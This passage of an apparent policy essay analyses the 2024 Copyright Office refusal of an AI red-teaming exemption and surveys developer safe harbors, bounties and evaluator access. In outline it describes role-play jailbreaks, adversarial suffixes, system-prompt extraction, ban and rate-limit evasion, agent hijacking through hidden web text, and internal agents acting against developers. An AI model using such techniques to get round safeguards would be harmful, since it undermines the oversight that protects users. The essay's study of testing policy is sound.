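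The supporters' draft rule also did not cover the testing they described. It would have protected testing on a lawfully acquired device, or on a computer whose owner or operator had agreed, but all their examples concerned companies that had not agreed. Perlmutter pointed out that a tester with the company's permission would not need an exemption, and she went on to consider unauthorized testing anyway.

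### Accounts, rate limits and refusals

The U.S. Copyright Office had to decide whether getting past the barriers around a chatbot is "circumvention" of a measure that "effectively controls access" to a work. The statute defines both phrases. Circumventing means descrambling, decrypting, or otherwise avoiding, bypassing, removing, deactivating or impairing a technological measure without the copyright owner's authority. A measure effectively controls access if, in ordinary operation, a person has to apply some information, process or treatment to get to the work. A password system is the textbook example because users must enter a password to get in.

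The supporters' first example was a banned researcher who returns with a new account, using a different credit card and phone number, or borrows a colleague's account. Perlmutter replied that the login system still works as intended in these cases, because it admits someone who has entered valid credentials. Most federal district courts that have considered the question hold that using a valid password is not circumvention, even when the user had no right to it. In a 2004 case, *I.M.S. v. Berkshire*, the defendant had entered another company's online service with a password generated by that company. The court held that this did not bypass the password system in its "gatekeeping capacity". Hacking the login system would be different, but nobody had proposed that.

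Perlmutter added that she was not endorsing the creation of new accounts after a ban, only saying that Section 1201 does not cover it. She relied on the view of most district courts, not all of them, and district courts do not bind one another. Still, this is the best-supported part of her reasoning, with five decisions supporting it.

The Hacking Policy Council said that researchers get around rate limits with "backoff" software, which waits a little longer each time the system returns an error. Perlmutter thought that this looked more like obeying the limit than evading it, and found that OpenAI teaches users how to do it in its documentation, with sample code. The other method the Council described was to keep changing the internet address that requests come from. Perlmutter was more tentative about this one, but cited *Couponcabin v. Savings.com*, a 2016 case in which a company had blocked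 traffic from certain internet providers. The court rejected the company's claim because the defendants could still reach the service through other providers. She also excluded rate limits on the broader ground that they do not require a user to supply anything, only to stop for a while.

The safeguards on output were the hardest of the three, and the most important for red-teaming. Perlmutter divided them into filters that screen what goes in or comes out, hidden instructions that the developer attaches to each question, and training that makes the model less likely to produce harmful text. None of them works like a lock that opens for people with the right key, because the system will answer an almost unlimited range of questions. They also separate harmful from harmless content imperfectly. In one study the supporters had cited, OpenAI's filters missed 60% of phishing-related content when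 nobody was trying to evade them. In a test of another system on 200 requests, the safeguards stopped nearly all the harmful ones but also 2% to 5% of the helpful ones.

Even if the safeguards did count as locks, Perlmutter doubted that a jailbreak circumvents them. A tester might hide a request for malware instructions in a role-play conversation, which the system processes like any other text. This defeats the safeguard's purpose without switching it off or damaging it, and the consequences for the tester depend on how the company interprets its terms of service. The closest example to real circumvention in the record was the "adversarial suffix", a string of apparently random characters that a tester adds to a question to make the model answer. Perlmutter thought that even this might not bypass the model's training any more than clever wording does.

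The academics had also mentioned fine-tuning, in which a user trains a model further on their own data. One of their sources showed that this can weaken a model's safety training, sometimes by accident. Perlmutter saw these accidents as a reason to doubt that safety training controls access to anything.

This part of her argument is sensible but less secure than the part about accounts. The statute includes the words "avoid" and "bypass", and in everyday English a prompt that gets past a filter has avoided it. She cited court decisions on passwords and blocked traffic, but none on prompts. A lawyer advising a university could tell researchers that the Copyright Office supported their position, but not that a judge had agreed.

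### What an exemption would have changed

Perlmutter's other argument, which does not depend on the meaning of "circumvention", is that companies could have obstructed testing even with an exemption. If the Librarian had granted it, Midjourney could still have banned a tester's email address and credit card, and OpenAI could still have capped the number of questions. Any company could have changed a model halfway through a study without notice, or stopped showing the raw scores from which a model chooses its next word, which researchers use to measure its behavior. None of these practices depends on Section 1201, and the academics had complained about most of them themselves.

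The supporters' own papers strengthened Perlmutter's case. She quoted, with added emphasis, the academics' statement that the risk of losing an account "by itself may dissuade researchers". She also quoted the safe harbor paper's statement that legal protection would not prevent account suspensions. Longpre and colleagues had made that point to justify their technical safe harbor, but in a proceeding that could deal only with a single statute, it read like an admission that they had chosen the wrong forum.

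This argument is hard to answer as a point about the remedy, but it is weaker as a claim that Section 1201 does no harm, because a researcher can have more than one reason to hold back. The academics had said that legal risk "compound[s]" the fear of a ban. A researcher might accept losing an account for the sake of a good study but refuse to risk a federal lawsuit. The statute would then be decisive for her, even though the company could also ban her. The causation argument therefore depends on the argument about circumvention more than it first appears to. If jailbreaking did violate Section 1201, the statute would not be harmless just because companies can also ban people.

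### Her verdict on the evidence

The *Masterkey* study was the supporters' best example of scaled-back research. Deng, Liu and colleagues left Ernie, a chatbot from the Chinese company Baidu, out of their main experiment and ran only a small test on it. They did so partly because Ernie works best in Chinese and they were testing in English, and partly because repeated failed jailbreaks led to account suspension, which made extensive trials impractical.

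The U.S. Copyright Office accepted what Deng, Liu and colleagues wrote about Baidu as "some evidence" that accounts and rate limits interfere with trustworthiness research. But Perlmutter was right that they did not say they could have bypassed Baidu's controls and had held back for fear of Section 1201, or of the law in general. The only penalty they mentioned was losing an account. Baidu is also an odd example to put before an American copyright official, because the company is Chinese and the same team had tested chatbots from OpenAI, Microsoft and Google without reporting any trouble.

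Perlmutter treated Reid Southen's bans from Midjourney in much the same way. She accepted them as some evidence that a company can obstruct research through its accounts, but noted that Southen had opened new accounts and finished the project, and that Midjourney had not invoked Section 1201 against him. She was less convincing about what the bans had cost him. Longpre and colleagues had written that repeated suspensions soon add up to hundreds of dollars, and she objected that they cited nothing in support. Southen was one of the paper's authors and had paid the fees. The paper should have said that this was the basis for the figure, but it is a modest claim from someone in a position to know. She also asked how the cost compared with a typical research budget, which is a reasonable question about a laboratory but less useful when the researcher is a freelance artist.

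Perlmutter found no example in the safe harbor paper of a study that anyone had dropped because of Section 1201. The paper offered three indirect signs that the statute was a problem. The first was that security researchers had once needed an exemption, but that exemption covered different work and rested on different evidence. The second was that OpenAI had accused the *New York Times* of hacking, but Perlmutter checked the court filing and found no clear link to Section 1201. The third was the petition for an AI bias research exemption, the same one she was deciding, and she replied that filing it could not count as proof that it was justified.

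She contrasted these examples with published studies in which researchers had tested hosted systems with no apparent difficulty. One team tried to make chatbots produce thirteen kinds of content that OpenAI's usage policy forbids, including hate speech, fraud and malware. Another attacked ChatGPT, Claude 2 and Google's Bard. Like the studies that the safe harbor paper lists, these show that company rules did not make such work impossible. But an official cannot cite a study that was abandoned before publication, and researchers do not usually mention in a technical paper that they were nervous about being sued.

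Perlmutter wrote that supporters might be able to show a chilling effect without lawsuits or threatening letters. But because she already doubted that a Section 1201 claim against a tester would succeed, she found "the absence of any concrete examples" significant. She was also unaware of any company that had used the statute to scare testers away. In effect, she wanted either a good legal reason for testers to be afraid or solid evidence that fear was stopping their work, and she decided that she had neither.

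Tim Boucher had said that Section 1201 stopped him from rechecking the flaw he found, but Perlmutter does not mention him in her discussion of the evidence. His statement would have weakened her claim that there were no specific examples, but it probably would not have changed the result. On her reading of the statute, his fear had no objective basis, and the rules require her to discount evidence from a single person's case.

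### The NTIA's disagreement

The National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), the Commerce Department agency that the Register must consult, read the same file and supported an exemption in *Exemptions to Permit Circumvention of Access Controls on Copyrighted Works* (2024), a letter and recommendations dated September 24. But NTIA shared the Register's doubt that several of the supposed locks fell under Section 1201. According to the U.S. Copyright Office, NTIA agreed with Perlmutter that neither opening a new account after a ban nor getting past a rate limit is circumvention.

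The two offices disagreed about using jailbreaks to extract a chatbot's system prompt, the hidden instructions that its developer has written and trained the model not to reveal. The NTIA thought that a researcher who did this would be circumventing a technological measure. This example fits the statute better than most of the supporters' examples, because the barrier protects a specific text that the developer is trying to keep people from reading. Perlmutter cited her general view of jailbreak prompts and did not address what makes this case different. But even if the NTIA was right, its point covers only a small part of trustworthiness research, since someone testing whether a chatbot gives worse advice to women does not usually need its system prompt.

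The NTIA and Perlmutter also weighed the researchers' statements differently. Some academics had described a chilling effect from Section 1201 separate from the risk of suspension, and the NTIA believed them. It did not think the terms of service undermined their account, since the penalty for breaking a contract may be lighter than the penalty for breaking the statute. Perlmutter called the statements vague because none of the academics named a study that they or anyone else had dropped. The statements are reasonable evidence that researchers were afraid but poor evidence of how much work was lost, and the rulemaking requires proof of an effect on what people do.

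The NTIA also complained that neither supporters nor opponents of an exemption have much incentive to examine whether a technical measure really falls under Section 1201. To win an exemption, the researchers had to suggest that their own work might be illegal, and arguing that the law did not apply to them would have undercut their petition. Their fears may still have been sincere, and Longpre and colleagues had raised similar worries before the hearing. But the researchers had an incentive to describe the legal danger as serious, which is a reason to prefer evidence that people gave in other settings.

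The NTIA considered the uncertainty itself a burden on research. It therefore asked the Register either to grant the exemption, if the testing involved circumvention, or to state explicitly that the testing did not involve circumvention. If she did not grant the exemption, the NTIA also wanted her to read the existing exemption for security research broadly enough to cover some trustworthiness research. It suggested that a biased or infringing answer might count as a security flaw.

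Perlmutter refused to read the security exemption more broadly because nobody had petitioned to expand it, she was not sure that the evidence would have supported an expansion, and the exemption also covers only lawfully acquired devices or testing with permission. Bias testing is easily confused with security research. The headline of IPWatchdog's *Copyright Office Denies Proposed AI Security Research Exemption in Triennial Rulemaking* (2024) describes the request as one for "AI security research", although its supporters had filed it because they thought bias testing was not security research.

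Perlmutter also said that she would have had "significant reservations" about the NTIA's version of the new exemption, which would have dropped the requirements of lawful acquisition and permission. Earlier exemptions were mostly for people who had lawfully obtained a device or a copy of a work, but this one would have been for people using somebody else's servers against the owner's wishes. She would have wanted to consider the risk of abuse, the cost to companies of answering large numbers of questions, and the effect on free or cheap services. She did not have to decide the point, but her reservations suggest that better evidence of fear might not have been enough to win the exemption.

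### How much of the fear the decision answers

Perlmutter's decision is strong evidence against the claim that Section 1201 was stopping people from testing hosted AI systems in the ordinary ways. It does not refute the broader fear of legal risk. She did not analyze whether a banned tester who returns might violate the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, which is the more serious danger for someone in Boucher's position. She also found that "contractual terms of service and their enforcement by the platforms" restrict the research.

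That finding makes it harder to cite Perlmutter for the view that the law is not the obstacle, because a contract is also a legal instrument. Fear of losing an account can cause a chilling effect, so she did accept some evidence of one, but she disagreed with the campaigners about its cause. She found almost no evidence that anyone had held back for fear of a lawsuit.

The refusal itself may have made testers safer. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law titled its commentary *A Partial Win for AI Red Teaming from the Copyright Office*, which is a fair description because the supporters lost the exemption but received an official explanation of why they probably did not need it. One of Perlmutter's reasons for refusing was that an exemption for good-faith research might imply that everyone outside it was breaking the law. Her interpretation also does not expire, whereas an exemption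 must be renewed every three years.

The Register's reading of the statute still protects researchers less than an exemption would. The Librarian's exemptions are regulations, so a researcher sued by a company under Section 1201 could rely on one as a defense. A judge might find the Register's expert opinion persuasive but would not have to follow it. She also said only that the testing "does not appear" to involve circumvention, and she limited her conclusions to the record before her, so a company could argue that a particular researcher had done something the record did not describe. Her explanation is also useful only to people who know about it, and it sits in the middle of a long document that also covers video games and the repair of commercial kitchen equipment.

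The decision probably changes the advice a university lawyer would give. It helps a freelancer like Boucher less, since Midjourney could have banned Boucher again the same day. Campaigners including Klyman and Longpre were again asking for safe harbors in early 2025, which is consistent with Perlmutter's view that their main problem was company control rather than the law.

### The 2026–27 rulemaking

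Perlmutter suggested that Congress might wish to act, and encouraged researchers to return in the next round if they could show that Section 1201 was affecting their work. That round is now under way. According to the U.S. Copyright Office's *Tenth Triennial Section 1201 Proceeding, 2027 Cycle* (2026), petitions were due by August 24, 2026, and on October 28 the Office published a notice sorting the requests for new or expanded exemptions into ten classes.

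It is unclear whether any of the ten classes covers AI research. The Office's page about the proceeding does not list their subjects. *The Copyright Office Renewed Every Repair Exemption but One* (Gayed, 2026), an investment newsletter's account of the notice, mentions six: captioning, disc playback, smart televisions, two classes on video games, and repair. The television class involves "jailbreaking", but in the older sense of removing restrictions on a device's software. The remaining four classes may include one on AI research, though no evidence of one has emerged.

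Gayed quotes the Office as confirming elsewhere in the notice that an existing exemption for academic text and data mining lets researchers at nonprofit institutions bypass locks to compile training data for AI models. This helps people who want to build a model but not those who want to test someone else's. The Office also intends to renew the exemption for security research, which would leave bias testers still unsure whether it covers them.

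Supporters of the ten proposed classes have until December 7, 2026 to submit their evidence. Opponents have until February 22, 2027, and replies are due on March 22. If AI researchers did petition in time, they will need to provide the evidence that was missing in 2024, such as a model protected by an actual access control, a company's letter that invokes Section 1201, or a named study that somebody abandoned because of that section. If they did not, their next chance should come in the following round, and any exemption from that round would probably not take effect before October 2030.

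## The view that developers should decide who tests, and on what terms

Developers could accept Perlmutter's finding that company control holds researchers back and still defend that control. They could argue that because they have to stop people from misusing their systems, they should choose who may attack those systems, how, and what happens to the results. No developer made this case to the Copyright Office, so it has to be inferred from the companies' rules and their critics' concessions.

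### Testing that looks like an attack

Suppose two people ask a chatbot how to make a virus spread more easily, and both disguise the request as dialogue for a novel. One is measuring how often the disguise works, and the other wants the answer. The company receives the same text from both, and the model may reply before either of them explains why she asked.

OpenAI has acknowledged a version of this problem in its bug bounty, a program that pays outsiders for reporting flaws. As of July 2024, its rules required researchers to use only their own accounts, report what they found promptly, and delete any data belonging to other people. OpenAI said the rules were "to help us distinguish between good-faith hacking and malicious attacks". They work well for judging someone afterwards, but less well for an automated filter that has to decide within seconds whether to block a user. Klyman and colleagues,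 who want much broader protection for testers, concede that it may be hard to tell researchers from malicious users when protecting accounts.

A broad immunity could also protect people who misuse AI systems, if claiming to do research were enough to keep their accounts open. Even honest research can produce dangerous findings. If a researcher publishes a universal jailbreak, a technique that gets a model to answer almost any forbidden question, anyone can use it until the company finds a fix.

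This argument is strong for research on biological weapons but weak for most trustworthiness research. A study of biased career advice, for example, does not look like an attack, and nobody could do much damage with its results. A policy designed around the most dangerous questions will be stricter than necessary for other research.

The argument also justifies account bans better than it justifies lawsuits. A company may have to close an account before it knows who the user is, but it decides whether to sue much later, when it can look at the person's name, notes and report. So it could promise not to sue honest testers without having to recognize them in real time.

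Companies also have ways to recognize some testers in advance. Until May 2026, Anthropic ran a program for reporting security flaws through HackerOne. It asked participants to register with a HackerOne email address and attach their HackerOne username to every request. Anthropic can also label an approved researcher's account so that its staff know what she is doing. The label lets the company treat her differently from a stranger who sends the same prompts, though it doesn't prove that she is honest.

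The developers' best argument may be that vetted testers can see more than the public can. Anyone can query a finished product, but a company has good reason not to show its internal data or unreleased models to everyone who asks. If it had to give every tester the same access, it would probably give them all very little.

### Promises not to sue

Anthropic's *Responsible Disclosure Policy*, last updated in February 2025, offers a safe harbor to security researchers. Anthropic promises not to take legal action over good-faith research into technical flaws, such as a badly configured server. The promise excludes "red-teaming, adversarial testing of our models" and problems with the content of a model's answers. Anthropic welcomes emailed reports of jailbreaks, but the promise does not cover the people who discover them.

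Even a security researcher qualifies only if Anthropic decides, "in our sole determination", that she acted in good faith. She must not tell anyone else about the flaw until the company gives her written notice, although Anthropic says it supports her right to publish and wants only to coordinate the timing. The policy does not promise to keep her account open.

In 2024, after reading an early draft of the safe harbor paper, OpenAI extended its legal protection to "model issues research". The bug bounty rules that contained this promise were confusing, because jailbreaks and other problems with the content of answers were also listed there as "strictly out of scope". Together, the two passages seem to mean that OpenAI would not pay for a jailbreak, and wanted people to report it through a separate form, but would still protect the person who found it. OpenAI explained that safety problems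 in a model are not "individual, discrete bugs that can be directly fixed", so they do not suit a program that pays per bug.

A bias researcher could argue that her work also counts as research into model issues. OpenAI's rules helped her by also taking precedence over any conflicting agreement, which might include the terms of use she had broken. In return, she had to keep the details of a vulnerability confidential until OpenAI authorized their release, which it aimed to do within 90 days. These terms are close to what Longpre and colleagues had proposed. OpenAI's widening of the rules is the clearest sign that a developer can protect some testing of its models without giving up control of its service.

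According to Klyman and colleagues, by February 2025 Google and Meta also protected security researchers from legal action, but not people testing a model's behavior more broadly. AI companies had promised the White House in July 2023 to encourage outsiders to find and report problems, and Klyman and colleagues judged that the companies had kept this promise unevenly.

On January 20, 2026, HackerOne (2026) published the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a standard promise that any of its customers can adopt. A company that adopts it agrees to treat good-faith AI research as authorized, to take no legal action over it, and to support a researcher if someone else makes a claim against her. The company also grants "limited exemptions" from restrictive terms of service. HackerOne lists safety bypasses and unintended outputs among what researchers may test, so the safe harbor covers much of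 what Anthropic's policy leaves out. Ilona Cohen, who had argued for the copyright exemption, told CyberScoop that the safe harbor builds on protections security researchers already had.

HackerOne's guidance also advises that a company should not have sole discretion to decide whether research was in good faith, and that it may not withdraw the protection afterwards because of a disagreement. If the company and the researcher cannot agree, they should look to established practice. This is better for researchers than Anthropic's wording, though no outside judge settles the dispute.

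Much of the effect of HackerOne's AI safe harbor depends on how many companies adopt it. HackerOne turns on its older safe harbor for security research by default in new programs, but customers have to choose the AI one. The announcement names Anthropic as a customer but doesn't name any adopters. The record of the disclosure program that Anthropic closed in May 2026 shows the security safe harbor but not the AI one. That program also kept Anthropic's "sole determination" clause, against HackerOne's advice, so a researcher could have read two different accounts of who would judge her.

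Adopting the AI safe harbor does not widen a program's scope either. A company could display the badge and still leave its main chatbot off the list of systems open to testing. HackerOne sells testing services, so it gains when more companies invite testers, but that interest matters little here because the promise's value depends on its wording and on who makes it.

### Bounties and research credits

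Researchers who want advance permission or payment can apply to one of several programs. Anthropic's *What is the External Researcher Access Program?* describes the one that may have the most applicants. Anthropic gives successful applicants $1,000 in API credits for work on AI safety and alignment, the effort to make AI systems behave as their developers intend. It sometimes receives thousands of applications in a week, reviews them once a month, and does not explain rejections.

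The free credits for safety research do not protect participants from enforcement of Anthropic's *Usage Policy*. Enforcement staff act when an organization's prompts break the policy more often than a set threshold allows, so a red-teamer could lose her account for doing the research the credits were meant to support. Anthropic says this is necessary to keep a large free program going. That is reasonable as far as cost is concerned, since checking thousands of research plans would take many people.

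Anthropic offers red-teamers two other routes. In one, a researcher who already works closely with an Anthropic employee can ask that person to seek an exemption for her, and if the company approves it, staff label her account. This is a form of the technical safe harbor, but Anthropic's written terms limit it to researchers with a connection inside the company. Longpre and colleagues had the impression that connections also helped people get access to OpenAI's programs.

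Anthropic takes the other route in its *Model Safety Bug Bounty Program*, which pays up to $35,000 for a new universal jailbreak. Anthropic wants jailbreaks that get past its classifiers, the filters around the model, and draw out detailed answers to a set of harmful biology questions. Accepted applicants must sign a nondisclosure agreement, and they get free access to a version of the model set aside for authorized red-teaming. They may say that they took part but may not publish a jailbreak without Anthropic's consent, even after the company has fixed it.

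OpenAI runs a similar private program, which it made permanent in July (OpenAI, 2026). It doubled the top reward to $50,000 for a universal jailbreak that defeats its biological safeguards. Applicants give their name, affiliation and experience. OpenAI, too, selects the participants and has them sign a nondisclosure agreement.

In March, OpenAI (2026) had also opened a public Safety Bug Bounty for faults that are not conventional security flaws. Most of the eligible faults involve agents, AI systems that take actions on a user's behalf. For example, hidden text on a web page might hijack a user's agent and make it leak her data. Such an attack must work at least half the time to qualify. OpenAI also pays for reports of ways to evade its account bans. General jailbreaks are out of scope, and bias is not on the list, although OpenAI may consider other flaws case by case if they lead directly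 to harm and it can take a specific step to fix them. A tendency to give women slightly worse advice would probably not qualify, however harmful it was, because it is unlikely to have a specific fix.

The programs differ most in what they protect a tester from and whether she can publish:

| Program | Promise not to sue | Protection from a ban | Who qualifies | Who may publish |
|---|---|---|---|---|
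| Anthropic, disclosure policy | Security research only | None stated | Anyone Anthropic judges to have followed the rules | The researcher, after notice from Anthropic |
| Anthropic, research credits | None stated | None | Safety researchers whom Anthropic selects | No limit stated |
| Anthropic, exemption for collaborators | None stated | Approved account carries a label | People working closely with its staff | Not stated |
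| Anthropic, model safety bounty | None stated | Authorized testing on a separate version of the model | Selected applicants | Only with Anthropic's consent |
| OpenAI, bug bounty rules of July 2024 | Security and "model issues research" | Unclear | Anyone who follows the rules | The researcher, once OpenAI authorizes it |
| OpenAI, Safety Bug Bounty | None stated at launch | None stated at launch | Open to applications from the public | Not stated at launch |
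| OpenAI, biology bounty | None stated | None stated | Selected applicants | Subject to a nondisclosure agreement |
| HackerOne, AI safe harbor | Yes, by companies that adopt it | Limited exemption from terms of service | Good-faith testers of systems in scope | Depends on the company's program |

A company that has invited someone to attack its model would have difficulty suing that person for doing so, even if it never promised not to. But neither company's bounty rules offer much to a researcher who wants to test a model for discrimination and publish the results under her own name. She could use Anthropic's ordinary API, with or without free credits, and hope to stay below the threshold.

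Trusted access for other purposes does not fill the gap. Under Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave selected organizations access to Mythos, a model with strong hacking abilities, so that they could find flaws in software rather than test the model itself. These partners also depended on Anthropic for permission to publish. At first they had to keep their findings inside the program. In May 2026, Quartz (2026) reported, Anthropic changed the rules to let them share vulnerabilities, tools and code with regulators, other companies and the public, provided they followed responsible disclosure standards.

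### METR inside Anthropic

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates the most advanced AI models, received the deepest access under any of these arrangements. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), published on October 15, announced that a METR team had begun receiving "employee-like access". According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), the team has six members, and Anthropic gave them company equipment and space in its offices.

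Anthropic makes the most persuasive version of the developers' case. It says that it wants to be publicly accountable but cannot publish everything relevant to safety, because some of it would help malicious users and some is commercially sensitive. It therefore shows the information to outsiders who can assess it and report their conclusions. Its conditions for evaluators include expertise and independence, which rules out anyone who holds shares in the company. It is working with SecureBio and the consulting firm Accenture, and has held early talks with others, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

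METR published two results of this work on November 5. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed with Anthropic that the catastrophic risk from its models as of July 15 was low. But METR disagreed with the company on an important point, because it thought it plausible that those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. Someone with only an ordinary public account could not have reached that conclusion, because it drew on an unpublished version of the risk report and extensive internal data.

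The second publication shows the drawback. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information, and METR could say that this had happened and whether its findings depended significantly on what was missing. METR could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but Anthropic removed "a majority of the evidence we found most informative". METR listed the important evidence it could and could not discuss, though it found some of the deletions hard to describe without revealing the confidential information.

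Anthropic told METR that it was removing confidential information "that could accelerate other AI developers". That is a reason to keep information from competitors more than from attackers, although a company worried about the speed of AI progress might also call it a safety reason. The subject matter probably explains much of the secrecy. An earlier METR pilot with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI examined the danger of AI agents inside the companies acting against their developers' wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* stated that the companies in that pilot had held back nothing that mattered to the conclusions, except where the report noted it.

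These redaction rules are much better than a nondisclosure agreement that forbids testers to describe their findings. Under the rules, readers know that something is missing and roughly how much it matters. But they cannot repeat the assessment, and have to trust METR instead of Anthropic. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at Hugging Face, said that evaluators' expertise and repeatable tests matter alongside access, EconoTimes reported.

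### Permission and independence

METR's staff are independent in that Anthropic neither employs nor directs them, but they are there because Anthropic invited them. A company that can choose its testers can choose ones whose questions it is willing to answer, and it can benefit from this without asking for a favorable result. Aswad (2026), in *Frontier AI and Independent Evaluations*, asked whether Anthropic's approach would create meaningful oversight.

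In September, Semafor's *Anthropic skirts UK safety review amid rising AI transparency concerns* (2026) reported that Anthropic had declined to submit its latest model to a leading British government institute for testing. The same day, the company said it would give "wide-ranging access" to an organization that had reviewed security incidents at OpenAI, apparently METR. By accepting one expert examiner and turning away another, Anthropic decided who would examine it, though it may have had good reasons and METR is a serious evaluator. A tester who may want to come back also has a reason to stay on good terms with the company. This does not show that METR softened its findings, and its disagreement over the warning threshold suggests that it did not.

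Developers who choose the testers also choose what gets tested. Anthropic and OpenAI pay outsiders to find biological jailbreaks, OpenAI also pays for reports of hijacked agents, and Anthropic let METR examine how far AI is speeding up the company's research. The companies want to know about these serious dangers. They have less reason to invite someone to test, as Reid Southen did, whether an image generator copies films, or to test whether a chatbot treats job applicants unfairly. Such findings may expose a company to lawsuits and bad publicity without helping it prevent a catastrophe. If vetted testing replaced independent research, work on those subjects would be among the first to disappear.

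A promise also binds only the company that makes it. HackerOne's safe harbor applies to systems that the adopting organization owns or controls, and Anthropic's policy excludes systems run by its suppliers. Someone who tests a shop's chatbot with the shop's permission may still need permission from the developer of the underlying model. Neither company's promise binds prosecutors. And a company can change its policy, though Anthropic says the old version still applies to flaws reported before a change.

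The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in July 2025, addresses several of these weaknesses. Companies can use this voluntary code to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. Its safety and security chapter commits signatories to give independent external evaluators free access to their most capable models and to publish the criteria for choosing evaluators. Signatories must not retaliate against these evaluators, legally or technically, for testing a model or publishing what they find. The ban on technical retaliation should cover closing an evaluator's account, which most of the promises made by American companies do not mention.

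The evaluators must meet conditions much like those in the researchers' own safe harbor proposal. They may not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, endanger public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, but the company normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. This limit is far shorter than the 90 days OpenAI aimed for, whereas one bounty keeps even a repaired jailbreak secret indefinitely.

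Companies still choose the evaluators under the Code, although they have to publish their criteria. The ban on retaliation protects the evaluators they admit and does not clearly extend to an ordinary user who starts testing without asking. The chapter also applies only to models that pose "systemic risk", and only to large-scale dangers such as biological weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control over AI, so a study of biased career advice would probably fall outside it. Anthropic, Google and OpenAI signed the Code, but Meta refused.

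## What an open letter can show about fear among researchers

On March 5, 2024, Longpre, Klyman and their co-authors released an open letter asking AI companies to protect outside testing, and more than 350 people eventually signed it. Supporters of legal protection have cited that number ever since. The signatures show that many people want testers protected, but they are weaker evidence that fear has stopped research.

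### The letter and its signers

ETCentric's *Researchers Call for Safe Harbor for the Evaluation of AI Tools* quotes the letter's central complaint, that "AI companies' policies can chill independent evaluation". The letter called for "simple policy changes", and DailyAI's *Researchers join open letter advocating for independent AI evaluations* (2024) reproduces the two main ones. They are short versions of the safe harbor paper's two proposals, which are legal protection that would "indemnify" good-faith research and independent review of researchers' applications to protect those who follow the rules from suspension.

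To indemnify someone usually means to cover their losses, but the safe harbor paper mainly calls for a promise not to sue. Anyone who read the letter literally was therefore endorsing a larger commitment than the one worked out in the paper. Most signers probably agreed with the general idea without studying the terms.

Eight people signed the blog post that launched the letter. The Knight First Amendment Institute at Columbia University, which published the post, lists them at MIT, Princeton, Stanford and Georgetown. Three were professors and four were students, one of them in law. Borhane Blili-Hamelin of the AI Risk and Vulnerability Alliance (ARVA), a group that works on flaws in AI systems, also helped write the letter. In *ARVA Announces Support for Open Letter on Voluntary Safe Harbor Protections*, Blili-Hamelin, Anderson and colleagues asked readers to sign the letter if they agreed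 and to "share it with your network". That is a normal way to gather signatures, but it reaches sympathetic people first.

At the launch, Longpre and colleagues reported "hundreds" of signatures. ETCentric soon counted more than 300, and by August the figure was more than 350. Klyman and colleagues still gave that figure in February 2025, so the count seems to have leveled off within months.

None of these accounts breaks the signers down by field or role. Longpre and colleagues described them as "researchers, practitioners, and advocates across disciplines", while ETCentric listed academics, journalists, lawyers and people in creative work. The Hacking Policy Council, citing the letter to the Copyright Office, called them "AI researchers and professionals", and the Federation of American Scientists, in a policy memo supporting the same cause, called them "leading AI researchers and advocates".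 Both left out the journalists and lawyers. Some journalists and lawyers may well test AI systems, but a lawyer who signs because she thinks the rules are unfair is giving an opinion about other people's work.

Some of the press coverage went further than the letter. The *Washington Post*, as quoted by ETCentric, wrote that companies were "growing aggressive at shutting outside auditors out of their systems". VentureBeat connected the letter with OpenAI's allegation that the *New York Times* had hacked ChatGPT, and printed a reply from the newspaper's lead lawyer, who said the *Times* had simply used OpenAI's products to look for evidence of copying. ETCentric attributed much of the interest in a safe harbor to a wish to learn how companies train their models, but neither of the letter's two main requests would have given researchers that information.

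### The argument from numbers

The academics attached the letter to their March 19, 2024 comment to the Copyright Office. On August 14, Klyman, Longpre and Harley Geiger, who represented the Hacking Policy Council, met officials from the Office and then filed a memorandum about the meeting. They argued that the number of signers demonstrated "broad marketplace concern and high likelihood of chilling effect". They presented the letter as evidence about the field as a whole and Reid Southen's bans from Midjourney as an individual case.

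The supporters also pointed out that the Office had considered related exemptions in earlier rounds without requiring lawsuits or cease-and-desist letters as proof of harm. That was a fair point, since people who obey a rule out of fear do not get sued for breaking it. But without such documents, the supporters needed other evidence of a widespread effect, and the letter was a large part of what they offered.

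The open letter said that company policies "can chill" evaluation. In March, the Hacking Policy Council was equally careful, telling the Office that bans and legal risks "can have chilling effects on research". By August, the group's memorandum was describing the letter as saying that legal risks "have chilling effects", which is more definite than the letter's own wording. Someone could sign the letter because she thought the danger was real, without knowing of any study that had suffered.

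Also, the letter asked companies to change their policies voluntarily, whereas the Copyright Office was deciding whether to grant an exemption from Section 1201. To connect the two, the memorandum cited the letter's complaint that AI testers lacked the protection security researchers had, and explained that this referred, "among other things", to the security exemption from Section 1201. It also cited the letter's support for the safe harbor paper, which does discuss Section 1201. Both connections plausibly reflect what the letter's authors had in mind, but they are weak evidence of what several hundred other signers feared, because someone worried only about losing her account had just as much reason to sign.

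The letter also has much the same authors as the other evidence. Klyman and Longpre helped to write it, co-wrote the paper it accompanied, joined the academics' comment and then presented the letter to the Office. Several hundred other people signed in support, but they were agreeing to wording they had not chosen. Treating the letter, the paper and the comment as three separate findings of a chilling effect therefore counts some people's views three times.

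Shira Perlmutter advised against the exemption in the U.S. Copyright Office's *Recommendation of the Register of Copyrights* (2024). The letter's sentence about chilling appears there in a footnote to the summary of the supporters' arguments, without the number of people who had signed.

### Why people sign

Isabella Struckman and Sofie Kupiec of MIT studied why people signed another AI letter. In March 2023, the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns on the dangers of advanced AI, called for a six-month pause in training the most powerful systems. The letter gathered over 50,000 signatures in less than two months. For *Why They're Worried*, Struckman and Kupiec (2023) emailed 143 early signers, heard back from 37, and interviewed 21 of those.

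Almost none of these signers had much hope that the letter would bring about a pause. Moshe Vardi, a computer scientist at Rice University, signed although he "disagreed with almost every line". Ricardo Baeza-Yates of Northeastern University thought the letter made the wrong request for the wrong reasons, and one anonymous signer had not read all of it. Many signed because a letter from well-known experts could draw the attention of developers, regulators or the public. Benjamin Rosman, a computer scientist in South Africa, said that "on average the sentiment is aligned with what I believe".

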